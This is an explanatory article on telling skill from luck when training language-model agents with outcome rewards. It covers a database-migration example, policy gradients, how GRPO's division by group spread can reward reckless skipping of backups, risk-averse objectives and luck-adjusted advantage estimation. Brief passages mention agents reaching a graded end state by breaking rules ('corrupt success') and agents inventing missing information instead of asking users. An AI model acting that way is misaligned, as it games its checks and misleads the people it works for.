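# Telling Luck from Skill When Rewarding AI Agents

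## What separates a good decision from a lucky result

Reinforcement learning trains an AI system by trial and error. The system acts, receives a numerical score called a reward, and becomes more likely to repeat actions that scored well. Developers use it to train AI agents, which are language models that can run commands, call software tools and talk to users to finish a task. Often the agent receives its reward only when the task is over. In *Stabilizing On-Policy Targeted Guidance in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026), for example, the reward stays at zero until the end of the run, then depends mainly on whether the agent completed the task.

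An outcome reward depends only on how an attempt ended. That ending depends partly on the agent's decisions and partly on chance, and a single score doesn't show how much each contributed. Working out what each action contributed is called credit assignment. Mesnard, Weber and colleagues (2021) point out in *Counterfactual Credit Assignment in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* that solving this problem requires separating skill from luck.

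### A database migration

Suppose an agent has to move a customer's database to a new server and can choose whether to back up the data first. Backing up always earns a reward of 0.9, slightly below the maximum of 1.0 because the backup takes time. Skipping the backup earns 1.0 if the migration succeeds, which happens with probability 0.95. With probability 0.05, the migration fails partway, the data are lost, and the reward is −10.

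On average, skipping earns 0.95 × 1.0 + 0.05 × (−10) = 0.45, half of what backing up earns, so it is the worse decision. But it gives the better result in 95% of runs, so someone who watched one run of each would nearly always see the careless agent earn more.

### The vocabulary of reinforcement learning

An episode, or trajectory, is the full record of one attempt at a task, written as τ = (s₀, a₀, r₀, s₁, a₁, r₁, …), where s is the situation the agent faces at each step, a is the action it takes and r is the reward it gets. For a language-model agent, this record is one long text. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) builds it by joining the opening instructions, the model's outputs and the environment's responses in the order they occurred.

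The policy, π(a | s), gives the probability of each action in each situation. Here the policy is the language model. *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) illustrates this with WebShop, a simulated online shop. The agent reads the current page and the shopping instruction, writes an action such as a search or a click on "buy now", and gets back the next page and a reward.

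The reward rₜ is the number the agent receives at step t. The return is the total over the episode, G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …. The discount factor γ is at most 1, and designers can set it lower to make later rewards count for less. The migration example has one reward, at the end, and no discounting, so the return is the final score.

The value of a situation s, V(s) = E[G | s], is the average return G a policy would get from there onward, where E averages over everything that might happen. The action value, Q(s, a) = E[G | s, a], is the average return when the next action a is also fixed. The advantage, A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s), measures how much better an action is, on average, than what the policy usually does in that situation. According to the survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), many training methods use the advantage instead of Q because subtracting the value makes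 the learning signal less noisy.

If an agent backs up half the time, the value before the choice is 0.675, the advantage of backing up is +0.225, and the advantage of skipping is −0.225. If it backs up nine times in ten, the value rises to 0.855 and the advantage of backing up shrinks to +0.045, because backing up is now close to what the agent does anyway. The record of an episode contains none of these averages. When the agent skips the backup and nothing goes wrong, the record includes the return of 1.0 but not the 5% risk.

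### Where chance enters an episode

Pan and Schölkopf (2024), in *Skill or Luck?*, give the example of two people who each pick their favourite lottery numbers, and one wins a million dollars. Their expected winnings were the same, so the winner chose no better than the loser. Chance could affect the players' picks or the draw. Similarly, it can affect an agent's episode through the actions the agent samples or through the environment's unpredictable responses. Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, add ambiguous task descriptions, the software that handles retries and timeouts, and the scoring function as sources of chance. When they put the hardest questions of GAIA, a test for AI assistants, to GPT-4o 64 times each, about 70% of the variance in results came from differences between attempts at the same question. For the stronger GPT-5, the share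 was about 37%.

Luck can come from the environment. In *Luck Is Not Skill*, Sakib (2026) trained an agent in a simulated back office where tools could fail once, hit a rate limit, stay down for the rest of the episode, return data from before the latest change, or cut a list short. With a fault rate of 25% per eligible call, about three quarters of episodes had at least one fault. *Re-executing Coding-Agent Evaluations* (2026) cites evidence that network availability, computing resources and the installation of software dependencies all affect whether a coding agent's tests and builds pass, and that outages can corrupt the reward.

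An agent's score also depends on the user, who is often played by another language model during training and testing. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) tested one agent on a set of online-retail tasks and changed only the model playing the customer. The agent's success rate ranged from 67.0% to 75.9%. On tasks that the agent had solved 60% of the time with a simulated customer, it succeeded only 39% of the time with real American participants, but on tasks it had never solved in simulation, it succeeded with them 30.8% of the time. *UserProxyBench* (2026) reports a similar spread, with one agent's mean reward ranging from .644 to .796 depending on the simulated user. When the user strayed from the assigned goal, which was uncommon, the agent's pass rate fell by .515 on average.

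A simulated user's errors can make an agent fail even when it did everything right, and how often this happens seems to depend heavily on the test. Annotators for *τ²-Bench* (2025) found errors this severe in 12% of retail conversations and 13% of airline ones, but in only 6% of those in a newer telecom set. *τ-Knowledge* (2026) reports them in 4 of 194 conversations. Careful test builders can therefore reduce this source of chance.

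The randomness in the agent's own sampling is harder to remove. A language model draws each word from a probability distribution, and one different word early on can change the rest of the attempt. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus tested coding agents on SWE-bench Verified, a collection of 500 real software issues, running each set-up ten times without changes, for 60,000 attempts in all. The share of issues solved differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points between the best and worst of ten runs, and attempts often diverged within the first few percent of their text. Setting the temperature to 0, so that the model should always pick its most probable next word, did not remove the variation, because the hardware and software that run the model introduce small numerical differences. One agent solved 34.4% of issues on an average attempt, 52.9% at least once in five attempts, and 15.5% on all five.

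*Divergent Paths* (2026) isolates the last step of a test in which the agent plays a doctor. The experimenters kept everything before the final diagnosis fixed and sampled that turn ten more times. Most of the new samples agreed with the original, but enough differed to limit how well the outcome could be predicted. Even with the full preceding record, the probability of ranking a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure could not exceed .89 to .95.

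Sampling an action involves luck only in a loose sense. The draw is random, but the policy sets the odds, and training is meant to change them. An agent that backs up half the time still takes the better action when it does back up, so Pan and Schölkopf count the effect of a sampled action as skill.

Finally, the grader can be wrong. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) audited five benchmarks and judged 15.3% of the sampled "fail" verdicts mistaken, mostly because the checker rejected acceptable work. *Veritas* (2026) found that the official grader accepted a wrong answer or rejected a correct one on 27 of the 82 tasks in one benchmark. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* audited problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% of them had tests that reject correct solutions.

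Most of this is faulty grading rather than random grading. A test that rejects a valid solution will usually reject it every time. In *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026), an AI judge scored the same finished episodes three times, and the overall success rate had a standard deviation of less than one percentage point, though individual verdicts can flip and cancel out in such an average. The distinction may not matter much to the agent. If two solutions are equally correct and a hidden test accepts only one, the agent needs luck to choose that one, however consistent the test is.

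### Judging the decision by what the agent could know

Decision quality is the expected return of an action given what the agent could know when it acted. It is written Q(h, a), where h is everything the agent has observed so far and a is the action. The idea predates AI agents. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, state that information available only after a decision is irrelevant to its quality. Outcome bias is the common mistake of letting such information affect the evaluation. They quote the psychologist Ward Edwards, who called a decision "a bet", and one judges a bet by its stakes and odds.

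Both matter in the migration example. If migrations broke fewer than about nine times in a thousand, skipping the backup would have the higher expected return and be the right decision, even in the run that destroyed the data. If the odds stayed at 5% but the reward for losing the data were −1 instead of −10, the two options would tie at 0.9. So if the designer chose the reward values badly, any judgment of the agent's decision based on them will be unreliable too.

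A decision can be good or bad, and so can its result, which gives four cases. The statistician Mark Otto names them in *Winning Isn't the Only Thing* (Amstat News, 2026), and *Lessons from Luck* (Nakayashiki, 2026) creates all four for AI agents. Each of its 256 invented tasks offers two tools that can do the same job, one that has worked in 80 to 93% of past runs and one that has worked in 50 to 70%.

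| | Good result | Bad result |
|---|---|---|
| **Good decision** | Deserved win: the reliable tool works | Bad beat: the reliable tool fails by chance |
| **Bad decision** | Dumb luck: the unreliable tool happens to work | Just deserts: the unreliable tool fails |

Nakayashiki kept only tasks where the reliable tool would still look clearly better even if it failed once more and the competing tool succeeded once more, so no single further result would be a reason to switch.

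A clean migration without a backup is dumb luck. Otto thinks this case does the most damage because the agent is rewarded before anyone notices that its process was flawed. The example has no real bad beat, where a good decision leads to a bad result. The closest case is an agent that makes a backup it turns out not to need and scores 0.9, when an agent that skipped the backup would have scored 1.0.

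### Where luck is hard to define

The migration example assumes that the agent can't tell beforehand whether a particular migration will fail. Suppose instead that every failure comes from a damaged index, and that a quick scan would find the damage but reduce the reward by 0.02. An agent that scans, and backs up only when it finds damage, earns 0.95 × 1.0 + 0.05 × 0.9 − 0.02 = 0.975 on average, more than either of the original options. Skipping both the scan and the backup still destroys data in one run out of twenty, but it would be odd to call that bad luck when the agent could easily have checked. The agent should also have scanned in the nineteen runs that went well. Baron and Hershey observe that "you should have gathered more information" is as true after a good outcome as after a bad one, even if people mostly think of it after a bad one.

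Luck and skill are also harder to separate when an agent can survive a fault. Sakib divides the variance in reward into a part explained by the environment's faults and a remainder. The "luck share" is the first part's proportion of the total. The remainder is "not pure skill", because the same fault may ruin one attempt but not another, depending on whether the agent retries.

Luck need not involve randomness. Mesnard and colleagues imagine Alice, new in town, who plays a soccer game badly and wins because her teammate Megan is excellent. Megan's ability is a settled fact, but Alice had no way of knowing about it before the game.

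A correct guess works in a similar way. According to *AppWorld-UL* (2026), one common failure of agents on underspecified tasks is to notice a problem and then invent the missing information instead of asking the user. Suppose a customer has two databases with similar names, and the agent migrates one without asking and picks the right one. Nothing here is random, and repeating the choice for this customer would succeed every time. The guessing would become apparent only across many customers. If the situation s in the formulas includes the customer's unspoken intention, the right pick has a high Q and counts as skill. Decision quality is measured given what the agent could know, so the success counts as luck, and the agent also scores lower for not asking if a question would have been little trouble.

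A result is sometimes fair evidence about the quality of a decision. After a disaster, such as the space-shuttle accidents Baron and Hershey mention, a judge who doesn't know what the decision maker knew may reasonably suspect that there were warning signs. Results can also teach people the odds when they don't already know them. Someone drawing cards from an unfamiliar deck learns something about the deck, but would learn nothing new by drawing from an ordinary deck and putting each card back.

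In Nakayashiki's experiment, a model wrote a lesson from a run in which the reliable tool had failed by chance. A fresh session of the same model then read the lesson, along with the full log, before choosing a tool for the next run. Across eleven models, the fresh session picked the worse tool 11.6% of the time, compared with 0.4% when it read an irrelevant note instead. The lesson raised the rate by about 4 percentage points when the log included a statement that failures were independent, and by about 18 points when it didn't. Switching tools is a clear mistake only in the tasks with that statement, because without it, a new failure might mean that the tool has just broken.

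## When outcome rewards average out luck and when they favour recklessness

The outcome of one migration is poor evidence about whether to make a backup, but an agent in training attempts the task many times. Over enough attempts, successes and failures occur in close to their true proportions. A method that weighs them correctly will teach the agent to back up, but several common shortcuts give them the wrong weight.

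### The policy gradient

Many methods for training language models use a policy gradient, a technique that *Variance Reduction for Policy Gradient with Action-Dependent Factorized Baselines* (2018) traces to work by Williams in 1992. Call the model's adjustable numbers θ and its average return J(θ). The gradient ∇J(θ) is the direction in which a small change to θ raises the average return fastest. Nobody can compute it exactly, so the training program estimates it in rounds:

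1. The agent attempts the task several times with its current policy.
2. The program takes the return G of each attempt and subtracts a baseline b, usually an estimate of what the agent earns on average.
3. For each action in the attempt, the program works out ∇ log π(a | s), the change to θ that makes this action more probable, and multiplies it by G − b.
4. It averages the results and moves θ a small distance in that direction.

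The policy gradient is ∇J(θ) = E[Σₜ ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ) (G − b)]. Following it makes an attempt's actions more likely when its return G is above the baseline b, and less likely when G is below b.

Subtracting the baseline b doesn't change the average direction of the update. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives a short proof. The probabilities of all actions add to 1 whatever θ is, so Σ π ∇ log π = Σ ∇π = ∇1 = 0, and the term containing b averages zero. The proof requires a baseline that doesn't depend on the action the agent chose, a condition that *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* (2026) also states.

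Suppose the agent skips the backup with probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)), where θ is a single parameter, and that p is currently 0.5. Then ∇ log π is +0.5 for skipping and −0.5 for backing up. The baseline is the value from before, 0.675.

| What happened | Probability | G − b | Push on θ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skipped, migration worked | 0.475 | +0.325 | +0.16 |
| Skipped, data lost | 0.025 | −10.675 | −5.34 |
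| Made a backup | 0.5 | +0.225 | −0.11 |

Nearly half of all attempts wrongly push the agent towards skipping. But a lost database pushes it away from skipping 33 times as hard as a clean migration pushes it towards it. The average push is −0.1125, which is the true gradient, so luck only adds noise here.

But the push from one attempt is very noisy. Its standard deviation is 0.85, more than seven times its average, so the agent needs roughly 230 attempts before the average push is two standard errors from zero. The baseline barely helps, since the standard deviation would be 0.91 without it. By the formula for the best constant baseline in *Beyond variance reduction* (2020), no other constant would do better than a baseline of 0.675. A baseline can remove only the noise that was predictable before the agent acted, and almost all the noise here comes from what happens afterwards.

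A baseline can also be hard to estimate. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), a widely used policy-gradient method, trains a second model to predict the value of each situation. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *RAGEN*, tested PPO on FrozenLake, a game in which the agent must cross a grid of slippery ice without falling into holes. A move goes in the intended direction only a third of the time. PPO was less stable there than a method without a value model, although it had done better on two other tasks. The researchers suspect that the randomness made the values too hard to learn. In one of their examples, an agent gave a poor command, slipped, and still received a high reward.

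### How noisy agents' results are

A handful of attempts is weak evidence of how well an agent does on one task. If an agent solves a task a third of the time, its success rate over eight attempts has a standard error of about 17 percentage points. Averaging over many tasks removes much of this noise from benchmark scores, but the coding agents that Bjarnason and colleagues tested on 500 issues still varied by several percentage points from run to run. They warn that a rise from 31% to 33% between two single runs may be due to chance. Setting the temperature to 0 didn't remove the variation, and it cut one agent's average from 31.4% to 20.4%.

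Scores seem to be noisier on longer tasks. *SaaS-Bench* (2026) tests agents on business software, and its scores varied most on complex tasks that span several applications, where an early difference has more chances to grow. On one such task, two models had the same best score, 0.80, but only one reproduced it reliably.

In *RAGEN-2*, Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026) trained a language model on FrozenLake at randomness settings from 0% to 100%, and its median success rate fell as randomness rose. They also tested a filter that keeps only tasks on which the agent's attempts earned very different rewards, because a spread in rewards usually means that some attempts were better than others. The filter clearly helped up to 50% randomness but gave no advantage at 80% and above, where much of the spread came from luck.

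### Failures too rare to see

If the agent skips the backup eight times, all eight migrations succeed with probability 0.95⁸ = 0.66. So in about two batches out of three, skipping has an average return of 1.0 and looks better than backing up. This doesn't bias the policy gradient, because the batches with failures offset the others on average. With one failure in eight, the average return from skipping drops to −0.375.

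However, failures can correct the agent only if they occur before training ends. Suppose migrations fail once in a thousand times and a failure costs 1,000 points. Skipping the backup then earns about zero on average, but 500 migrations in a row succeed with probability 0.61. Most training runs with 500 skipped backups would therefore contain no evidence against skipping, and no choice of baseline or learning rate could supply it.

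The correction can also come too late. Suppose the agent already skips the backup nearly always, and in one batch it skips in all eight attempts and loses the data once. If the baseline is the average of the eight returns, the seven successes get positive weights, and the failure gets a negative weight equal in size to their sum. Because the agent made the same choice in every attempt, the effects on that choice's probability cancel, and the agent learns nothing about backups from the failure, however large the penalty. An agent that still backs up one time in twenty produces a batch without any backups 66% of the time.

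Small samples can also make an agent too cautious. If a risky but worthwhile action fails early, the agent may stop trying it and never learn that it was worth the risk.

### Losses that cost too little

Suppose the grader gives a lost database a score of 0 instead of −10. Skipping the backup then averages 0.95, compared with 0.9 for backing up. More attempts only make the agent more confident in the wrong choice, because the reward itself ranks the options wrongly. Any score for data loss above −1 has this effect.

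The lowest possible reward is often zero. FrozenLake in *RAGEN* gives 1 for reaching the goal and 0 for everything else, so falling into a hole scores the same as running out of moves. A minimum of zero does no harm by itself. If making backups carried no penalty and earned the full 1.0, it would still score higher on average than skipping them. The problem arises when the reward penalises precautions but not disasters. A designer can cause this by accident by adding a small penalty for time or computation to a reward that otherwise records only pass or fail.

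The score can leave out some losses. A grader that checks only the final state gives full marks to a corrupt success, a run that reaches the required end state by breaking rules. Training only on successful runs ignores how bad the failures were, and the resulting policy copies the actions from the successful runs but "cannot re-create the luck", as Russo (2026) puts it in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*.

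### Dividing by the spread of the group

Even a reward that prices every loss in full can go wrong on its way into the update. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which Shao, Wang and colleagues (2024) introduced in *DeepSeekMath*, does without a value model by comparing several attempts at the same task. The advantage of attempt i is

Aᵢ = (Gᵢ − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group).

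Suppose a group of eight attempts has four with a backup and four without. If no migration fails, the returns are four 0.9s and four 1.0s. The mean is 0.95 and the standard deviation is 0.05, so each attempt without a backup has an advantage of +1 and each attempt with one has −1. If one migration without a backup fails, the mean falls to −0.425 and the standard deviation rises to 3.62. The three lucky attempts without a backup then have an advantage of +0.39 each and the failed one has −2.65, so the total for the four is about −1.5.

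| Failures among the four skips | Probability | Sum of skip advantages, GRPO | Sum without the division |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.815 | +4.0 | +0.2 |
| One | 0.171 | −1.5 | −5.3 |
| Two | 0.014 | −2.3 | −10.8 |
| Average | | +3.0 | −0.9 |

Three or four failures occur too rarely to affect the averages. With the division, the expected sum is about +3, so the update makes the agent more likely to skip. If the program only subtracts the mean, the expected sum is −0.9, so the update correctly makes the agent less likely to skip.

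The division goes wrong because each group has its own standard deviation. In a group without failures, the gap of 0.1 between the two choices is the only spread, and dividing by 0.05 magnifies it. In a group with a failure, the failure creates the spread, and dividing by 3.62 shrinks the penalty. The division therefore also caps losses. No attempt in a group of eight can have an advantage below −√7, about −2.65, so raising the penalty for data loss from 10 to 10,000 would change almost nothing. Skipping is the worse choice once more than about nine migrations in a thousand fail, but with the division, the update keeps favouring it until about one in four fails.

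The calculation assumes that each attempt has its own luck, that the group splits evenly, and that the program makes one update per group. If the agent instead chooses at random each time, so that the split can be uneven, the expected sum is still about +2.8. Larger groups help because a group with many failures has a more stable standard deviation, but by my reckoning of the same example, an evenly split group of 64 still gives the wrong sign and one of 128 gives the right one. Smaller groups are worse. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) points out that with two attempts, the division keeps only the sign of the difference in reward. If one attempt skips the backup and the other makes it, the skip gets the higher reward 95% of the time, and the size of the loss in the other 5% has no effect on the update.

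So the division favours whatever wins most often, which is reckless only when the wins are small and the losses large. *RAGEN* includes a task with the opposite pattern, in which one option always pays 0.15 and the other pays 1 with probability 0.25 and otherwise nothing. The risky option pays more on average, but the safe one pays more three times out of four. In an evenly split group of eight, the expected sum for the risky option is about −0.5 with the division and +0.2 without it, so GRPO would make the agent too cautious. In a group of 16, the size Wang and colleagues used, the sum with the division is about +0.4, which favours the risky option, again if each attempt has its own luck.

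With pass-or-fail rewards and an even split, the division can't reverse the order of two actions. This is because all successes count the same, and for any total number of successes, the better action has more of them on average.

Bereket and Leskovec (2025), in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, tested what the division does when outcomes are random. Their models predicted the probability of a yes-or-no event and earned a reward based on the probability they had given the actual result. In a simulation with 20 categories of question, GRPO pushed predictions to the lowest available probability when the true one was below one half, and to the highest when it was above. They then trained a language model, Qwen3-4B, on results from real experiments to predict whether suppressing a gene would have a strong effect on a cell. The average gap between the predicted probabilities and the actual frequencies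 was 0.29 with GRPO. It was at most 0.04 with PPO, with GRPO without the division, and with a method that compares each attempt with the mean of the others. Accuracy was nearly the same for all four methods and did not reveal the problem, because it measures only whether predictions fall on the right side of 50%.

The mechanism resembles the one in the migration example, except that all attempts in a group face the same outcome in this experiment, while each migration has its own luck. Once a model's predictions cluster above one half, a "no" outcome spreads the rewards more widely than a "yes", and dividing by that spread shrinks the penalty for having been too confident. *AlphaBet* (2026), which trains agents to forecast events, leaves out the division for the same reason, but shows that the distortion can also flatten the predictions or shift probability from one outcome to another, rather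 than always causing overconfidence.

### What the remedies cost

Running more attempts reduces the noise, but halving it takes four times as many, and attempts by agents are expensive. Bjarnason and colleagues collected 60,000 attempts, which used 25.58 billion tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. They recommend calculating beforehand how many runs a test needs to detect the improvement its designers expect.

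In training, more attempts per task usually means fewer tasks. In *RAGEN*, Wang and colleagues compared ways of dividing a fixed number of attempts. Four per task led to better results than 32 on two unfamiliar games, but one per task did badly on FrozenLake. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (2025) found that larger groups of attempts on an arithmetic puzzle gave more stability at the start but no other benefit. Arithmetic has no unlucky outcomes, so the puzzle isn't much of a test for the migration problem, where a group of eight is too small and 128 might be enough.

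Liu and colleagues propose a method called Dr. GRPO, which stops dividing by the standard deviation of the group's returns and by the length of the response. The result is the ordinary policy gradient multiplied by a constant, which appears because the group mean includes the attempt's own return. The constant changes only the size of the step.

Dropping the division requires no extra attempts and improved results in several experiments. The arithmetic study found that the division generally lowered final performance. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) found faster improvement and higher peak rewards without the division on open-ended writing and similar tasks, where graders give partial scores. In its example, one group has scores of 0, 0.5 and 1 and another has 0.45, 0.5 and 0.55, but the division makes them look almost equally varied.

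Removing the division by the group's standard deviation may also have drawbacks, as results on the FrozenLake task suggest. In *RAGEN-2*, Wang and colleagues report a peak success rate there of 70.9% for GRPO but only 23.2% for Dr. GRPO, while the two methods were within a point of each other on the other three tasks. Dr. GRPO makes two changes at once, so removing the division may not be responsible. It plausibly could be, because the division makes a weak agent learn more from its rare successes. If one attempt in sixteen succeeds, the division raises that success's advantage from 0.94 to 3.9. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, prove that for right-or-wrong rewards, the spread within a group sets the size of the update. A developer who removes the division therefore also changes how much each task counts, and may have to adjust the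 learning rate.

DAPO discards groups in which every attempt scored the same. This saves computation but introduces its own bias. *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (2026) proves that the estimated advantages in the remaining groups are wrong on average, and that dividing by the standard deviation only rescales the error.

**Penalising losses in full** requires developers to decide how large the penalty for a lost database should be, and to build a training environment where the agent can lose one. It also produces very large updates to the model. In *RAGEN*, sudden spikes in the size of the gradient usually marked the point after which training didn't recover. Developers can limit the size of each update, but a limit that applies mainly to disasters effectively caps losses again. PPO's limit, which restricts how far an action's probability can move in one round, seems less harmful,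 since Bereket and Leskovec found that it didn't distort their models' predictions.

A designer who knows the odds can expose rare failures with less compute by having half the simulated migrations fail and scoring each failure −0.1. Skipping still averages 0.45, but eight attempts in a row now succeed only 0.4% of the time. The drawback is that the agent practises with migrations that fail ten times too often, and it may act on those odds later.

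**Risk-averse objectives.** Instead of the average return over all episodes, training can maximise the average over the worst share α of them, called conditional value at risk (CVaR). *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) writes this as CVaR_α(G) = E[G | G ≤ VaR_α(G)], where VaR_α(G), the value at risk, is the return at the upper edge of the worst share. When many episodes tie at that return, as they do here, the average includes only enough of them to fill the share. The paper describes earlier work that trained language models on CVaR so that they would avoid very poor responses.

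For α = 0.1, the worst tenth of migrations without a backup is half failures and half successes, with an average return of −4.5. Backing up still scores 0.9. CVaR can also compensate when the reward understates the harm of a failure. If a lost database scores 0, skipping the backup has the higher average return, but its CVaR is only 0.5, so a risk-averse agent would still back up.

The same caution makes an agent trained on CVaR reject good bets. If only five migrations in a thousand failed, skipping the backup would be the right decision, with an average return of 0.945, but its CVaR would be 0.45, so the agent would keep making backups. In the *RAGEN* task that offers a guaranteed 0.15, the agent would refuse the better option for any α below about 0.88. The designer has to choose α by judging how much average performance to give up for safety.

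CVaR also makes poor use of data, because with α = 0.1 only the worst tenth of attempts count directly. *Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients* (2026) cites several earlier attempts to reduce the number of samples CVaR needs. *RiskPO* (2025), which uses a different risk-averse objective to train language models on tasks with checkable answers, reports better sample efficiency and less premature overconfidence than training on the average. That result may not carry over to agents whose worst outcomes depend on rare events in the environment. If eight migrations without a backup all succeed, even the worst tenth of them won't show the risk of skipping the backup.

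## Splitting an episode's return into skill and luck

Subtracting a baseline leaves most of the noise in the migration example. Removing the rest requires estimating how much of each return was due to chance. The value function can provide this estimate because it tracks how the agent's expected return changes at every step.

### The derivation

Suppose the agent is in situation s, takes action a, receives reward r and arrives in situation s′. Its prospects have changed by r + γV(s′) − V(s), which is the reward it just received, plus what it can now expect, minus what it could expect before. Adding and subtracting Q(s, a) splits this change in two:

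r + γV(s′) − V(s) = [Q(s, a) − V(s)] + [r + γV(s′) − Q(s, a)]

The first bracket is the advantage A, the effect of choosing this action. The second, B, is the difference between what actually followed the action and what follows it on average. In *Skill or Luck?*, Pan and Schölkopf call the first part skill and the second luck. They model the environment as a second player, "nature", that moves after the agent and draws the next situation from fixed probabilities, so B is the advantage of nature's move.

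For a whole episode, multiply the change at step t by γᵗ and add up the steps. Every value between the first and the last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so these values cancel. The value after the end is zero, which leaves

G = V(s₀) + Σₜ γᵗAₜ + Σₜ γᵗBₜ.

The luck terms average to zero because Q(s, a) is by definition the average of r + γV(s′). The skill terms also average to zero as long as the agent follows the policy that V describes.

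For an agent that skips the backup half the time, the starting value is 0.675 and the three possible runs split like this:

| Run | Starting value | Skill | Luck | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backed up | 0.675 | +0.225 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Skipped, migration worked | 0.675 | −0.225 | +0.55 | 1.0 |
| Skipped, data lost | 0.675 | −0.225 | −10.45 | −10.0 |

The successful skip has the highest return of the three but a negative skill term. Its luck of +0.55 occurs 19 times as often as the failed skip's −10.45, so the two cancel on average. If the training program used only the skill terms, every attempt would push θ by −0.1125, which is the true gradient. Without the split, the agent needed roughly 230 attempts to get a clear signal.

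Luck in this sense accounts for 98% of the variance in returns. Sakib's luck share would be only 49% here, because it counts only the variance that the environment's faults explain after averaging over the agent's choices. A failed migration does no harm to an agent with a backup, so much of the damage depends on the fault and the choice together. Sakib's measure does not count that part as luck.

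The 2024 formula treats the reward as fixed once the situation and action are known, so its luck term covers only which situation comes next. But the migration's reward is random even when both are known. *Direct Advantage Estimation for Scalable and Sample-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Pan and Schölkopf, 2026) provides the wider definition used above. It also replaces the situation s with the history h, as the definition of decision quality does. A correct guess between two similarly named databases therefore counts as luck.

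### Learning both parts from data

Nobody hands the training program V and Q, so it has to estimate the parts from recorded attempts. Pan, Gürtler and colleagues (2021), in *Direct Advantage Estimation*, proposed learning the advantages directly. A neural network outputs a starting value V̂ and an advantage Â for each action, and training adjusts them until they account for the recorded returns as well as possible, by minimising the average of

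(G − Σₜ γᵗÂₜ − V̂(s₀))².

The estimated advantages in each situation must average to zero when weighted by the policy's action probabilities. Otherwise the network could raise all the advantages, lower the starting value to match, and fit the data equally well. The method (DAE) beat generalized advantage estimation, a strong standard method, on most of the environments in three sets of control tasks.

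DAE has no luck term. This does no systematic harm when the attempts come from the current policy, because luck then only adds noise around the right answer. But developers like to reuse attempts from earlier versions of the policy, which is called off-policy learning, and then the omission can bias the estimates. In an example from Pan and Schölkopf, a coin flip either ends the episode with no reward or leads to a choice between rewards of 1 and 0. Suppose the policy being evaluated picks each equally often, while the policy that produced the data picked the 1 nine times in ten. The true starting value is 0.25, but by their formula DAE would estimate about 0.13, however much data it had.

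The off-policy version adds an estimated luck term B̂, which must average zero over everything the environment might have done next. Enforcing this requires the environment's probabilities, so a second network learns them. It sorts what happened next into one of 16 types and estimates how likely each type was beforehand. The luck term is the score of the type that occurred minus the average score over all the types. Adding the second network raised training time from about 2 hours to about 15.

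The experiments used MinAtar, a set of five simplified Atari games, and changed only the way the program estimated values. One version made no correction at all, one corrected for skill (DAE), and one corrected for both skill and luck. Tree Backup, an older off-policy method, served as a comparison. In the three games with random events, the average scores when each update drew on 32 steps of play were:

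| Game | No correction | Skill only | Skill and luck | Tree Backup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 2 | 215 | 269 | 39 |
| Freeway | 8 | 59 | 63 | 5 |
| Seaquest | 4 | 822 | 1,225 | 266 |

Most of the gain came from the skill correction. The luck correction added about 50% in Seaquest but only 7% in Freeway. It should make no difference in the two games without random events, and overall the two DAE versions did perform alike there, although the luck correction helped slightly in Space Invaders. The researchers attribute this to the agent not seeing the full state of that game, so the effects of hidden information look random to it.

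The 2026 follow-up tested this on a larger scale, with 47 full Atari games. To save computation, Pan and Schölkopf had the second network predict a compact summary of the next screen instead of the screen itself. Their agent matched Rainbow, an established game-playing method, with a tenth of the training data, though it also had a deeper network than the original Rainbow. Setting the luck term to zero cut its score from 2.79 to 1.75. Atari games are deterministic, and the only randomness the testers added was to sometimes repeat the agent's previous action. Much of what the luck term captured was therefore information the agent lacked, just as Alice didn't know how good a teammate Megan was. Eight types of outcome worked as well as sixteen, but four were too few.

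That is encouraging for cases like the migration, where two types of outcome would be enough. But a language-model agent also differs from an Atari player in that its actions are pieces of text, most of which it will never try. Pan and Schölkopf (2026), in *On the Variance of Temporal Difference Learning and its Reduction*, studied this problem in an artificial chain of eight situations. With 16 or more possible actions and only eight recorded runs from each situation, the advantage estimates became unreliable, although the resulting value estimates still had smaller errors than those of the standard method. They also leave open whether a program can easily estimate the luck term without a model of the environment, and such a model would be hard to build for a customer's live systems. Neither follow-up study trained a language model.

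### Luck-adjusted scores in poker

Poker researchers needed to separate luck from skill for a different reason, to find out who was the better player. In 2015, four professionals played 80,000 hands over seven days against a program called Claudico. They won by more than 9 big blinds per 100 hands (a big blind is the larger of the two forced bets that open a hand). Professionals consider that margin huge, yet *AIVAT* (Burch, Schmid and colleagues, 2016) describes the result as only on the edge of statistical significance.

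AIVAT, short for action-informed value assessment tool, corrects each hand's winnings for luck. It starts from a rough value function u, which estimates how good a player's position is after each possible card. For every card dealt, it adds a correction to the winnings:

(average of u over all the cards that could have come) − u(the card that came)

This is the luck term with its sign reversed and u in place of the true values. It lowers the player's score after a lucky card and raises it after an unlucky one.

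The corrections average zero even if u is badly wrong, because the tester knows the exact probability of every card. The same is true in the migration example if the tester knows that 5% of migrations fail. Suppose the tester's u gives a successful migration 1 and a lost database 0, which is far too generous. The average of u is 0.95, so a success gets a correction of −0.05 and a failure gets +0.95. The corrected scores are 0.95 and −9.05, which still average 0.45, but their standard deviation drops only a little, from 2.40 to 2.18. If u rated the lost database correctly at −10, every run without a backup would score exactly 0.45. The quality of u therefore affects how much noise the corrections remove, but not the average score. Because the corrections average zero, players also can't improve their expected score by adapting their play to them.

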